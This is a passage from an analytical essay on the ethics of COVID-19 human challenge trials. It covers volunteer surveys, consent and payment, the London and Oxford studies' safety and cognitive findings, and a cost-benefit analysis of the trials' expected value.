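1Day Sooner also argued that prospective volunteers should have a voice in decisions made to protect them. The letter's signatories asked officials to give "substantial weight" to the wishes of informed volunteers. They suggested that volunteers help plan the conditions of isolation, and that an additional review panel might include people representing them. If a competent adult understands a risk and wants to take it to help others, a committee that forbids it for her own good overrides her judgement about her own life.

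This is a strong reason to consult volunteers about how a trial will treat them, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. The policy committee of the research ethics association PRIMR pointed out, in a reply to Singer and Chappell, that consent does not replace the other conditions on research. The rules also protect people who would join because they needed money or had misunderstood the danger, and those people are unlikely to campaign for trials.

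Another difficulty is that 1Day Sooner recruited volunteers as well as representing them. Eyal's own institution, the Rutgers Center for Population-Level Bioethics, wrote in *Open letter supports human challenge trials for vaccines against COVID-19* (2020) that the group "advocates for challenge trials and recruits and organizes volunteers". People who first hear of a trial from its advocates may get a favourable account of the danger. For example, the open letter's signatories wrote that infection would be safer in a well-run trial than outside it, but that should reassure only people who would have caught the virus anyway.

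However, the research team, not 1Day Sooner, decided who entered the British trial, after its own screening and consent process. 1Day Sooner also pressed the researchers, for instance by calling on them to publish their full plans before recruiting.

### A survey of people who signed up

Critics feared that challenge trials would attract people who were reckless, poor or badly informed. Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*. They emailed 9,976 people who had registered with 1Day Sooner by late May 2020, and 1,911 gave usable answers to a 45-minute online survey. For comparison, a survey company recruited 999 adults meant to resemble the US population. Marsh and colleagues pre-registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

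However, they were not neutral. Marsh and Eyal had signed the open letter, and their co-authors Morrison and Rose were the founders of 1Day Sooner. The organisation's budget also limited the sample size.

Volunteers chose their three main reasons for signing up from a list of ten. Helping others and potentially saving lives was chosen by 96 percent, and contributing to medicine by 79 percent. Only 15 percent chose the likelihood of catching the virus anyway, although it was prominent in the ethical defence of the trials. Four percent chose the money.

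People may describe their motives generously, so their past behaviour and circumstances are better evidence:

| | Prospective volunteers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had given blood | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| Had given significant sums to charity | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Had registered as a bone marrow donor | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Had registered to donate organs after death | 85.8% | 47.4% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 11.0% | 21.8% |
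| Bachelor's degree or higher | 77% | 52% |
| Had health insurance | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On a standard questionnaire about risky activities, the volunteers reported being less willing than the comparison group to gamble or to take risks with their health and safety. They were more willing to take social risks, such as challenging authority, and risks in sport and leisure.

The comparison group is a weak point. Nearly 10 percent of its members claimed to have donated a kidney or part of their liver while alive, which is far higher than the true rate, and Marsh and colleagues discounted that answer. If many members answered carelessly, their other answers are doubtful too. Careless answers tend towards the middle of a scale, which would make the group look more willing to take foolish risks than it was, and the volunteers look prudent by comparison.

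The income and education figures are more convincing, and they count against the fear that the trials could recruit only desperate people. Earlier studies of healthy research volunteers had usually found that money was the main motive, though most people had other motives too. But nobody had offered the 1Day Sooner volunteers money when they signed up, so their answers are weak evidence of who would have volunteered for a known sum.

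The survey also doesn't show that the volunteers understood the risk of COVID-19. Its general questionnaire covered everyday risks. Marsh and colleagues asked separately about the dangers of a COVID-19 trial, but couldn't mark the answers right or wrong because scientists had not yet agreed on the risks. They also acknowledged that some volunteers might have been too optimistic or have expected to benefit personally.

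The largest gap is between the people who answered and the 36 young adults the UK team later selected. Over 80 percent of respondents lived in the United States and only 2.3 percent, about 44 people, in the United Kingdom. More than half were over 35, while the UK study took nobody older than 30. Clicking a button on a website is also a much smaller step than entering a quarantine unit, and Marsh and colleagues could not know how many respondents would have entered one.

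### What the British public thought

The UK researchers also surveyed 2,441 adults about challenge studies in October 2020, during a second wave and before any vaccine was approved (Barker, Collet and colleagues, 2022, *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2*). Most respondents came from the polling company YouGov's volunteer panel, and 304 answered through community networks and social media. All respondents first watched a short animation explaining challenge studies. Another 57 people joined online focus groups.

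Before the survey, 78 percent of respondents had heard nothing of a COVID-19 challenge study. By the end, 69 percent agreed that one should take place in the UK, but only 33 percent were willing to be deliberately infected themselves. Barker and colleagues inferred that people thought the benefits outweighed the risks for society but not for themselves. Age may explain much of the gap. The survey asked everybody, whether or not they could have joined a trial, and 62 percent of respondents were 45 or older. It was consistent for many of them to approve of a trial in people in their twenties but refuse to be infected themselves.

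The 69 percent figure also calls for some caution, because the sample was not random and the animation was the only explanation many respondents had received. Some participants wrongly believed that deliberate infection was a normal step in testing any vaccine. Christopher Chiu, the scientist who led the UK trial, was a co-author.

The consultation had practical effects, though. Because 81 percent of respondents said they would want to talk to people close to them before deciding, the trial team sent the information and consent forms early and arranged a phone call with a doctor or nurse before the first visit. The team also wrote a document for volunteers' employers and began talks about specialist psychological support during the trial.

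### Two of the volunteers

The few published accounts by trial participants are more direct evidence of what participants understood than the surveys, which covered people who might have taken part. But volunteers who speak to journalists may not be typical.

For *Why I volunteered to be infected with coronavirus*, Geddes (2021) interviewed Jacob Hopkins, a 23-year-old history student, days before his infection. Hopkins had signed up the previous summer after seeing an advertisement on Facebook, and said he began to think about the risks only afterwards. His main worry was long COVID, because its long-term effects were unknown. He had already donated stem cells to a stranger, which fits the survey's description of the volunteers. According to Flam's *34 volunteered to get covid; here’s what was learned*, Hopkins heard back from the study just before Christmas and became the first person the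 team infected.

Registering did not commit Hopkins to anything, and he had months to consider the risks. By March he could describe the procedure, the immediate aim of finding a dose, and the danger that worried him most. But he had also spent months avoiding the virus at his supermarket job so that he would still qualify, and he had explained his decision to his family and a reporter. A person in that position may find it hard to back out, even if nobody is pressing him to go on.

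His reason for taking part also changed. He had first hoped to help find a vaccine, and once Britain had vaccines, he hoped to help produce more for poorer countries. That benefit depended on a later vaccine trial that was still only planned, so his consent was sound only if the researchers had been clear about how uncertain the benefit was.

Alastair Fraser-Urquhart was 18 when he volunteered, and he told The Independent (*‘If I get seriously ill, it’s worth it’*) that his parents were not overjoyed. In Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?*, he recalled lying with his head over the edge of a table while staff in sealed hoods counted down the seconds and dripped the virus into his nose. He said it was about the scariest thing he had ever done. He was clearly aware of the danger, but he has also worked for 1Day Sooner, so his account comes from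 within the campaign for challenge trials.

Fraser-Urquhart later complained that "ethical hand-wringing" had delayed the trial until it carried the most risk and the least benefit. He had a point about the benefit, because regulators had approved several vaccines before he was infected. His claim about risk is harder to accept because the known risk of death had fallen by then. The known risk of lasting illness, however, had risen.

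### Paying volunteers

Hopkins said he would receive £4,500, in instalments over a year because he had to return for follow-up tests. The researchers based payments on the UK living wage and the time volunteers gave up, and an ethics committee reviewed the sums. If the money covered only the roughly 17 days in quarantine, it would come to about £11 an hour, including sleep. Under this approach, volunteers are paid for time and inconvenience, not danger, so a common cold study with the same schedule would pay the same.

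A working group on paying COVID-19 challenge volunteers, whose members included Smiley, Largent and Fernandez Lynch, divided payment into three parts. Reimbursement covers a volunteer's expenses, compensation covers her time and burdens, and an incentive is anything extra that researchers offer to attract enough people. The group saw no need for special payment rules for challenge trials, because payment has the same purposes and raises the same worries in other research.

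Some people think that volunteers should be paid for risk as well. Employers often pay more for dangerous work, and it seems unfair that scientists, staff and vaccine companies earn money from a trial while volunteers are paid as if they faced no risk. Extra payment would also give researchers a financial reason to make the study safer.

In a survey of the public by Barker and colleagues, 74 percent agreed that money might tempt people in financial difficulty to ignore the danger. One focus group member under 31 said that even £500 would tempt them. But in an interview reposted in East Devon Watch's *‘If I die, better to die gloriously’* (2020), 1Day Sooner member Seán McPartlin said the would-be participants he had telephoned seemed uninterested in the money. They had come forward through a campaign, however, so their attitudes are weak evidence of what would tempt everyone else.

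Higher pay can also make people more wary. Knowable Magazine's *First, do harm* describes a malaria challenge trial in Kenya that paid $480 for three weeks, about five times what an unskilled worker would typically earn. Several participants said that a higher offer would have made them suspect that the researchers were hiding a greater risk. This suggests that the money had not stopped them from thinking about the risk.

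The objection that payment is unfair to poorer people is harder to answer. Even if every volunteer understands the risk, payment will appeal most to those who need the money, so they will bear more of the danger of research that benefits everyone. But refusing to pay them leaves them just as poor and removes an option that some would reasonably choose. The UK trial paid properly for volunteers' time and kept the risk low, which limits this problem but doesn't solve it. The low risk matters more than the exact sum, because people who join mainly for the money are then unlikely to be seriously harmed.

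### What valid consent required

Volunteers first had to understand what they were agreeing to. 1Day Sooner called for several tests of comprehension, and the signatories excluded children and prisoners. Tests are useful because a signature is weak evidence that someone has understood. The University of Oxford's (2022) information document for a later COVID-19 challenge trial ran to 36 pages, though it mentioned the possibility of long COVID near the front.

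Volunteers also needed to know their own risk, not just the average. The Imperial College London team that ran the 2021 trial used a calculator called QCOVID when seeking consent. QCOVID estimates a person's chance of needing hospital treatment or dying, based on details such as age, sex, ethnicity and weight. A 30-year-old with no risk factors had about a one in 4,900 chance of needing hospital treatment.

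PRIMR doubted that anybody could be fully informed about such a new disease. Its committee suggested recruiting health workers for trials of treatments and vaccines, since they would understand the information better and were already at risk. They probably would have understood more, but a nurse might find it harder than a student to refuse a request connected with her employer, and hospitals could not easily spare her. Researchers could admit what they did not know and also tell volunteers what help they would get if something went wrong. For a later study, Imperial College London (2023) promised specialist care for severe or lasting symptoms and access to its insurance for long-term problems. Such a promise matters most in countries like the United States, where volunteers might otherwise have to pay their own medical bills.

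Consent also had to be free from pressure. Volunteers received the forms early and could talk to their families before the first visit, which gave them a chance to refuse without a researcher in the room. A payment schedule can pressure volunteers to stay if they lose most of the money by leaving early.

The right to withdraw was the most complicated part of consent. The Jenner Institute (2026) told volunteers in the information sheet for a UK challenge study that they could withdraw at any time, but that anyone who became infected would have to stay in the unit until at least the tenth day, or longer if still infectious. Hopkins understood the 2021 trial the same way, and expected to go home only once tests showed that he could not infect anyone else.

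The two statements are compatible if volunteers who withdrew from the research still had to stay in the building. Volunteers therefore had to consent to confinement in advance, knowing they might want to leave halfway through. Refusing further checks could also make their infection more dangerous.

Hopkins was due to spend two days in the quarantine unit before receiving the virus, while doctors checked that he was still healthy and had not already had COVID-19. Until the drops went into his nose, he could change his mind and go home without having risked infection.

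## What did the UK study do, and what did it find?

Between March and July 2021, a team in London put drops of the coronavirus into the noses of 36 young adults, the first volunteers researchers had deliberately exposed to it. Nobody received a vaccine, unlike in the trial that Eyal and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. The team wanted to find a dose that would infect at least half of the volunteers without making them seriously ill, and to record how the infection developed. Later trials could then use the same virus and dose to test vaccines and drugs. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results.

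### Who ran the study and who paid for it

Imperial College London led the study with hVIVO, a company that runs challenge trials under contract, and the Royal Free Hospital in London housed the volunteers. The Vaccine Taskforce, which the UK government set up in 2020 to secure vaccines, funded the study. Killingley and colleagues name the Taskforce as the funder, but *Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Williams, Craig and colleagues, names the Royal Free. According to The Pharma Letter's *COVID-19 human challenge study set for launch in UK*, hVIVO's contract covered making the virus as well as running the study, and could be worth about £10 million, depending on how many volunteers took part.

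The main paper has four authors who worked for the Taskforce and six who worked for hVIVO, so people with a stake in a good result helped write it. An independent safety board also assessed the data, which gives some protection against a flattering account.

### The ethics review

In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published eight criteria for COVID-19 challenge trials. Several repeated the ordinary conditions for research on healthy people, such as low risk and informed consent. The others required researchers to consult the public, coordinate with funders and regulators, choose a suitable site and have a specialised independent committee review the trial.

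The UK's Health Research Authority formed such a committee in mid-2020. Its 18 members came from existing ethics committees. Twelve had relevant professional expertise and six were lay members, three of whom had never worked in health care or clinical research. The Authority included some people with no experience of challenge trials to avoid bias in favour of the method. It then trained all the members with material based on the WHO criteria. The WHO wrote those criteria on the assumption that a COVID-19 challenge trial that met them could be acceptable, so the committee's job was to judge this particular study rather than COVID-19 challenge trials in general.

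The committee reviewed the study in two parts. It considered the screening of volunteers in November 2020 and approved it in December, then considered the infection itself in December and approved it in February 2021. The researchers could start looking for volunteers before the committee had decided whether they could infect any of them. Williams and colleagues think the two-part review saved time and gave the committee several chances to reconsider the risks as the pandemic changed.

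They call the process a model of good practice, but they are largely judging their own work, since they include members of the committee, the lead researchers of both the UK's COVID-19 challenge studies, and people who had helped to write the WHO criteria. More informatively, they report that some committee members who knew challenge trials well thought that malaria trials, which ethics committees had approved for years, could be seen as riskier than infecting healthy young adults with the coronavirus.

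### Why it was not legally a clinical trial

Under UK regulations, a study is a clinical trial only if it investigates a medicine. The researchers discussed their plans with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, and concluded that their study was not a clinical trial, because a virus given to cause an infection is not a medicine. For the same reason, the MHRA does not regulate challenge viruses. Some volunteers received a drug as a precaution, but the study was not investigating that drug.

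Whether a study legally counts as a clinical trial depends on what researchers are testing, not on how dangerous it is. A trial of a new cough medicine would have counted, but this study, which deliberately infected people with a pandemic virus, did not. The team still followed many of the rules for clinical trials. It manufactured the virus to the standard required for medicines and reported to a steering committee as well as the safety board.

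The discussions with the regulator also delayed the study's entry in the public register ClinicalTrials.gov until after the first volunteers had joined. The delay is less worrying because the ethics committee had the full plan by then.

### From 26,937 registrations to 36 volunteers

On the study's website, 26,937 people registered their interest. The team phoned 6,135 of them and reached 2,419. Of those reached, 593, or about one in four, were no longer interested, which supports the doubts about online sign-ups. Others were the wrong age, lived abroad, had already had COVID-19 or had received a vaccine.

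That left 187 people for a full assessment. Doctors took their medical histories, tested their blood and breathing, scanned their hearts and X-rayed their chests. The team rejected 148 of them, most often because of their medical history (45 people). Eleven had antibodies from an earlier infection, and six scored too high on the QCOVID risk calculator. The team accepted nobody whose estimated risk of dying if infected was higher than a healthy 30-year-old's, which was one in 250,000. Three others withdrew.

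The remaining 36 were about one in 750 of those who had registered. They were between 18 and 29 years old, 26 were men, and 33 were white. Such strict selection made the study safer, but it also made the results little evidence of how the same infection would affect anyone older or less healthy.

### How the team limited the danger

The first safeguard was a low dose. The team started at 10 TCID50, where one TCID50 is the amount of virus that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it. A WHO advisory group had suggested starting at 100, but the team chose a lower dose because laboratory and hamster experiments suggested that this virus infects very easily. Influenza and RSV studies typically use between 10,000 and a million TCID50, mainly because adults have some immunity to those viruses from earlier exposure. The team had planned to raise the dose if too few volunteers became infected,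 but did not need to.

Volunteers entered the unit two days before receiving the virus, and staff checked that they had no other respiratory infection. The team exposed three sentinel volunteers before anyone else. If the virus had made them unexpectedly ill, the team could have stopped before exposing the other seven people in the first group. HIC-Vac, a network of challenge trial researchers, reported in March 2021 that the three had gone home after two weeks in isolation.

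A sentinel group can reveal only harms that appear quickly. The team enrolled its first volunteer on 6 March and its last on 8 July, so even the earliest volunteers had been followed for only about four months when the last one joined, which was too short to see whether any effect lasted a year.

The team planned to give the antiviral drug remdesivir to any of the first ten volunteers who became infected, without waiting for symptoms. Treatment would begin once two swabs in a row, taken 12 hours apart, contained a measurable amount of virus. Six of the ten became infected and received the drug. It made no clear difference to their symptoms or the amount of virus they carried, though six people are too few to tell whether it works. Remdesivir had already failed in hospital patients, so it was probably a weaker safeguard than the selection and close monitoring of volunteers.

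The safety board and the steering committee then reviewed the results and judged that early remdesivir was unnecessary. The next group again began with three sentinels, this time without the drug. Groups of seven, seven and nine people followed.

Every volunteer had a private room, where lower air pressure kept the virus from escaping into the rest of the hospital. Staff monitored the volunteers around the clock, tested their blood and breathing daily, and scanned their lungs on the fifth day, then scanned the infected volunteers again on the tenth. Every volunteer had to stay at least 14 days after exposure. All the infected volunteers still had measurable virus on day 14, so some stayed up to five days longer, until their swabs met the conditions for release.

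After the team stopped giving early remdesivir, it kept a mixture of laboratory-made antibodies ready as a rescue therapy. A volunteer would receive it for a persistent fever, fast heartbeat or severe cough, for more than mild changes on a lung scan, or for blood oxygen of 94 percent or below. Nobody met any of these conditions, so the team never used the antibodies.

### What happened to the volunteers

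Two of the 36 volunteers had caught the virus naturally between screening and exposure. Killingley and colleagues discovered this later from stored blood samples and left them out of the main analysis. Of the other 34, 18 (53 percent) became infected, which met the study's target.

The virus appeared in the throat about 40 hours after exposure and in the nose after about 58, and it peaked around the fifth day. Live virus remained in the nose for about ten days on average. Sixteen of the 18 infected volunteers had mild to moderate, mostly cold-like symptoms, and seven had a temperature above 37.8°C. The two volunteers without symptoms also carried large amounts of virus. The lung scans showed no sign of disease.

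No participant had a serious adverse event, meaning one that kills, threatens life, disables, or requires hospital treatment. Participants had 18 milder events that the virus probably or possibly caused, mostly temporary falls in white blood cell counts.

The absence of serious harm is good news, but it is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose each infected volunteer had a chance p of a serious event. The chance that all 18 would escape is:

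(1 − p)¹⁸

If young adults had a 1 percent risk of needing hospital treatment, as estimated in early 2020, the chance that none of the infected volunteers would need it was about 83 percent. The study would probably have gone just as well if the pessimists had been right about the risk. The chance falls below 5 percent only if the risk is above about 15 percent, so the results rule out only very large risks. Killingley and colleagues acknowledge that a study this small could not detect rare harms. Most of the evidence that the risk was low came from records of people who had caught the virus in ordinary life.

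The study produced information that field research could hardly have provided. The researchers tested infected volunteers daily with the rapid home tests that many people were then using. Half of these volunteers carried live virus for at least a day before their first positive result. Killingley and colleagues estimated that testing twice a week would still detect an infection before 70 to 80 percent of the live virus had been produced. Chiu later said that these findings influenced the UK's policy on how often people should test (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*).

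### Lost smell

The most common lasting problem was a disturbed sense of smell. It affected 15 of the 18 infected volunteers, nine of whom could smell nothing for a time. The team tested this by having volunteers identify 40 smells on scratch-and-sniff cards. Scores were lowest six or seven days after the other symptoms peaked.

Eleven volunteers still had a partly disturbed sense of smell at day 28, and five did at day 180. Two of the five said that some things smelled wrong, two felt that their sense of smell was slightly weaker although their scores were back to normal, and one still had a measurable deficit. That volunteer had identified 31 smells before the infection, nine on day 11, 17 on day 90 and 23 on day 180. Six volunteers received advice on smell training, and two of them also took short courses of steroids.

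Chiu said at the 2025 dengue symposium that smell had fully recovered or greatly improved in everyone by six months. This is accurate, but five of the 18 people infected is still more than a quarter. Most people would probably not call a weaker sense of smell a serious injury, and doctors classified none of these cases as one. It was a common harm, though, and for some volunteers it lasted much longer than the quarantine.

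### Memory and thinking

Two years later, Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024) reported a more troubling result in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. They had tested the volunteers' memory, attention, reaction time, planning and reasoning with 11 short tasks on a tablet computer. The volunteers did the tasks on the two days before exposure, every day in quarantine, and at five follow-up visits over the next year, which every volunteer attended.

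Trender and colleagues combined each volunteer's 11 results into one score and subtracted the volunteer's pre-exposure score. This removes stable differences between people, such as education or natural ability. They then compared the 18 infected volunteers with the 16 who received the virus but did not become infected. They expected the infected group to do worse while ill and to recover within a year.

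The infected group did worse at every stage, and there was no clear sign that the gap was closing:

| Stage | Infected minus uninfected | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | +0.22 | −0.33 to 0.77 | 0.427 |
| Quarantine | −0.74 | −1.23 to −0.25 | 0.004 |
| Day 30 | −1.03 | −1.66 to −0.39 | 0.003 |
| Day 90 | −0.90 | −1.57 to −0.24 | 0.009 |
| Day 180 | −0.70 | −1.38 to −0.03 | 0.042 |
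| Day 270 | −1.04 | −1.77 to −0.31 | 0.007 |
| Day 360 | −0.76 | −1.52 to −0.01 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if infection made no difference. The study's own scale is hard to interpret. The average gap per task was about 0.4 standard deviations, measured against a large sample of the general population. A drop of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. The largest differences were in remembering pictures of objects and in planning.

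No volunteer reported lasting problems with memory or concentration. Trender and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been too small to notice. But the doctors at the follow-up visits asked open questions about general health and never asked specifically about thinking or memory, so someone who had become slightly more forgetful might not have thought to mention it.

### How strong is the cognitive evidence?

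The sample was small, so a few unusual scores could have had a large effect on the averages. Nobody had calculated in advance how many volunteers the cognitive tests would need, because cognition was not the study's main purpose.

Infection was also not randomised. Everybody received the same dose, and who became infected depended on differences between their bodies and perhaps on chance. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* (Lindeboom, Worlock and colleagues, 2024), another study of 16 of the volunteers, found that high activity of one immune gene, HLA-DQA2, before exposure was associated with avoiding a sustained infection. So the two groups probably differed biologically from the start. Subtracting each person's starting score removes any existing difference in ability, but not a difference in how the two groups would have changed over the following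 year anyway.

Infected volunteers also felt ill, lost their sense of smell, often stayed longer in quarantine and would usually have known that they were infected. Any of these could have affected how well they performed or how hard they tried, at least for the first few weeks. These differences are a less convincing explanation for a gap a year later.

The p-values in the table are not corrected for the number of tests, and running several tests raises the chance of getting at least one low p-value by luck. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the six tests after exposure, that gives 0.0083. The p-values for quarantine, day 30 and day 270 are still below the threshold. Day 90 narrowly misses it, and so do day 180 and day 360. The evidence of a gap one year later is therefore weak when taken alone.

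The main result does not depend on those six tests. Trender and colleagues first ran a single test of whether the two groups differed across the whole period, and they did. However, the abstract and the results section give different figures for it:

- The abstract gives F(1,34) = 7.58, with a p-value of 0.009.
- The results section gives F(1,32) = 10.687, with a p-value of 0.003.

F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. In a comparison of two groups, the second number in brackets is the number of volunteers minus two, so the abstract's figure implies 36 volunteers and the other figure implies 34. Trender and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 36 but got F(1,34) = 8.006, which does not match the abstract either. All three results point the same way, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it is unexplained.

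Several checks support the finding. Volunteers get better at some tasks with practice, so Trender and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that showed no practice effect, and the gap remained. Fifteen volunteers caught respiratory infections at home during the year, but these were more common in the uninfected group, which should have narrowed the gap. Trender and colleagues also cite a study of more than 112,000 people in England, which found deficits of a similar size after short illnesses with the original virus. That study was much larger but, unlike the challenge study, had no test scores from before infection.

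The researchers also measured proteins in the blood that can indicate brain injury. One, GFAP, was higher in the infected group on day 14 than would be expected from their starting levels. Two others showed no clear difference, and the test for a fourth was unreliable. This is at most a hint of a physical cause. Three of the researchers, including the paper's first and last authors, own or work for companies that sell cognitive tests, which gives them an interest in showing that such tests can detect subtle changes.

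A small average loss after infection seems more likely than not, but how long it lasted and whether it mattered in daily life are much less certain.

### Was the risk really bounded?

The risk to a volunteer is bounded if researchers have good evidence beforehand of how bad the harm could reasonably be and how likely it is. Supporters of the trials relied on a similar idea when they argued that young adults faced a small risk, comparable to that of donating a kidney.

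By 2021 the description fitted death and hospital treatment well. The researchers had good estimates of both, the estimates were very low, and most of the safeguards worked against severe illness. But the team knew that it did not understand the lasting effects, and it followed the volunteers for a year partly for that reason. Follow-up detects harm but does not prevent it. The rescue antibodies could treat a volunteer whose blood oxygen was falling, but there was no equivalent treatment for one whose memory had become slightly less precise. The rule that volunteers could go home once their swabs met certain conditions did not address that harm either.

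The cognitive result also changes the kind of harm that a volunteer should consider. A one in 250,000 risk of death is unlikely to affect anyone in a study of 36 people. An average drop in scores across 18 people could come from a small loss in many of them or a larger loss in a few, but either way the harm would not be rare. Because the last tests took place at about day 360, the study sets a minimum for how long the effect lasted but can't show when, or whether, it ended.

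These findings don't make the study reckless, because the losses were too slight for any volunteer to report and many people would accept them for a good cause. But "low risk" is accurate only for severe illness. A fuller description would be a very low risk of death or hospital treatment, a high chance of losing some sense of smell for weeks or months, and an uncertain chance of a slight but long-lasting effect on memory and planning. The researchers could not have told volunteers this in 2021, because they learned much of it by studying those volunteers.

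### The Oxford study of people with some immunity

Most people soon had some immunity to the coronavirus from infection or vaccination, so a challenge trial that worked only in people without immunity would have been of little use for testing new vaccines. The University of Oxford ran a second study to find a dose that would infect people who had already had COVID-19. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*.

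The volunteers were again healthy people aged 18 to 30. All had recovered from COVID-19 at least three months earlier without lasting symptoms. The team screened 70 people and exposed 36 of them, in five groups of six to eight, to the same virus the London team had used. The first group received the London dose of 10 units. Each later group received ten times the dose of the one before, up to 100,000 units, the highest concentration the researchers had. The safety board reviewed the results before each increase.

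Nobody developed a sustained infection, even at 10,000 times the London dose. Five volunteers had a brief, weak infection, and two of those did not meet the researchers' preset definition of infection. Half of the volunteers tested positive at some point, but in most cases the swabs probably picked up what was left of the drops in their noses.

Two volunteers in the first group received antibodies although they felt well, because the rules at that stage required treatment after two positive swabs in a row. The treatment may have shortened those infections. The team later reserved treatment for volunteers with warning signs, and nobody needed it. No volunteer had a serious adverse event or symptoms of long COVID from the study.

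The Oxford study did not meet its goal of infecting about half of the volunteers. It still showed that earlier infection, often combined with vaccination, gave strong protection against the original virus. The protection did not extend to newer variants, and 14 of the 36 volunteers later caught the omicron variant at home. Jackson and colleagues could not separate the effects of virus dose and vaccination, because the study ran from May 2021 to November 2022, while the UK was vaccinating its population. None of the eight people given the lowest dose of virus had been vaccinated, but seven of the eight given the highest had received three vaccine doses.

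The volunteers also could not have known about the findings on memory when they signed up, because Trender and colleagues published them in September 2024, almost two years after the last of these 36 people had joined.

### Coronavirus challenge studies since then

Researchers in Singapore have since started their own study with the delta variant, modelled on the London one. In Britain, most of the later work is by MUSICC, an international research group led by Imperial College London, with funding from the European Union and the vaccine foundation CEPI. It aims to develop vaccines that stop people from catching and spreading coronaviruses, instead of only preventing severe disease. Imperial College London's *Global human challenge consortium to push for next generation of vaccines* describes a plan to give small groups of young, healthy volunteers either an experimental vaccine or a placebo,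 then expose them to the COVID-19 virus or to a coronavirus that causes colds. This design is much closer to what Eyal and colleagues proposed in 2020.

In March 2026 Interna Therapeutics (2026) announced an agreement with the University of Oxford for a challenge trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, that would test a nasal spray meant to block the virus. The company's scientific president called the trial "very likely to be successful", but he has an interest in saying so. Because it would test a medicine, this study should count as a clinical trial under the rule that exempted the London one.

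Researchers are also studying the volunteers who resisted infection in London. According to Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, the UK research agency ARIA has given £7.5 million to a group that includes Imperial College London to find out how some people avoid infection. The long-term aim is a medicine that protects against any respiratory virus.

In August 2026 MUSICC invited volunteers for its second challenge study, COVHIC003, which the Jenner Institute describes as an attempt to develop a challenge model for omicron subvariants. The upper age limit is 50, up from 30 in the 2021 study. According to Imperial College London, volunteers stay in quarantine for up to 13 days, then return for four visits over six months, half the follow-up period of the earlier studies.

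There are good reasons to be less cautious than in 2021. Almost everyone in Britain now has some immunity, and researchers know far more about the disease. Trender and colleagues also note that newer variants may affect memory and thinking less than the original virus did. But older volunteers face a higher risk. The most worrying result of the London study was memory loss that was still present after a year, and six months of follow-up is too short to test for that.

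## Did the pandemic's stakes justify the trials?

People who say the pandemic justified the trials may mean that its stakes made the research valuable enough to be worth a risk to volunteers, or that they relaxed the rules on what researchers may do to anyone. Eyal and colleagues made only the first claim. Someone can accept it and still think the rules should have stayed as they were.

### What a challenge trial was expected to save

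Eyal and colleagues thought their plan could save several months and thousands of lives "or conceivably millions", but they did not model the gain.

A group of statisticians and economists did. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated several ways of testing the same imaginary vaccine. They assumed that the trial began on 1 August 2020 and that the vaccine prevented half of infections. Their assumptions about time, in days, explain most of the result:

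| Stage | Traditional field trial | Challenge trial |
|---|---|---|
| Making the virus and finding the dose | 0 | 30 to 120 |
| Recruiting volunteers | 120 | 1 |
| Giving two vaccine doses and waiting for immunity | 56 | 56 |
| Watching for infections | 180 | 14 |
| Preparing and reviewing the licence application | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 476 | 221 to 311 |

Compared with a traditional field trial, the challenge trial saves 285 days of recruiting and waiting, but preparation takes up 30 to 120 of them. Berry and colleagues also modelled a faster kind of field trial, an adaptive one, in which researchers check the results every month and stop as soon as the answer is clear. This design took 246 to 306 days. If the challenge trial needed only 30 days to set up, it finished about a month before the adaptive trial and prevented 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths in the United States.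 When preparation took longer and the virus was spreading quickly, the adaptive trial usually did better.

The figure of 8,000 also depends on the country giving out ten million doses a day from the moment of approval, far more than the US campaign ever did.

The expected benefit was still enormous compared with the risk. Berry and colleagues' trial had 250 volunteers. If all of them became infected and each ran the early estimate of a 0.03 percent risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be:

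250 × 0.0003 = 0.075

Even if the trial had only a one in a hundred chance of saving those 8,000 lives, the expected benefit would be 80 lives, about a thousand times the expected loss. Supporters could therefore doubt the timetable, concede that the trial would probably achieve nothing, and still think it worth preparing.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The main uncertainty was how long it would take to prepare the trials. According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, Stanley Plotkin and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought a few months would be enough, while a group of challenge trial experts estimated a year or more at the usual pace.

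The number of volunteers was another problem. In Berry and colleagues' design only 200 people would receive the vaccine before exposure. If a side effect strikes one person in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one case among them is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Berry and colleagues thought that the US regulator was unlikely to approve a vaccine on that basis, so they added a safety study of 5,000 people, to run during the 120 days of paperwork. With 5,200 vaccinated people, the chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that common rises to over 99 percent, though much rarer side effects could still be missed. The extra study avoids delay only if regulators are willing to review the application before the safety data are complete.

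The inference from young volunteers to older people was weaker. Eyal and colleagues had planned to compare the two groups' immune responses, but that comparison is informative only if scientists know which response protects people, and in 2020 they did not. A challenge trial might have helped identify that response, but regulators would then have had to trust a marker discovered a few weeks earlier in a small group of healthy adults.

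A serious accident could also have done harm far outside the trial. If a volunteer had died, some people might have lost confidence in vaccines in general, and the more the world needed a vaccine, the more deaths that loss of confidence would have caused. The pandemic therefore increased both the value of a successful trial and the harm a serious accident could do.

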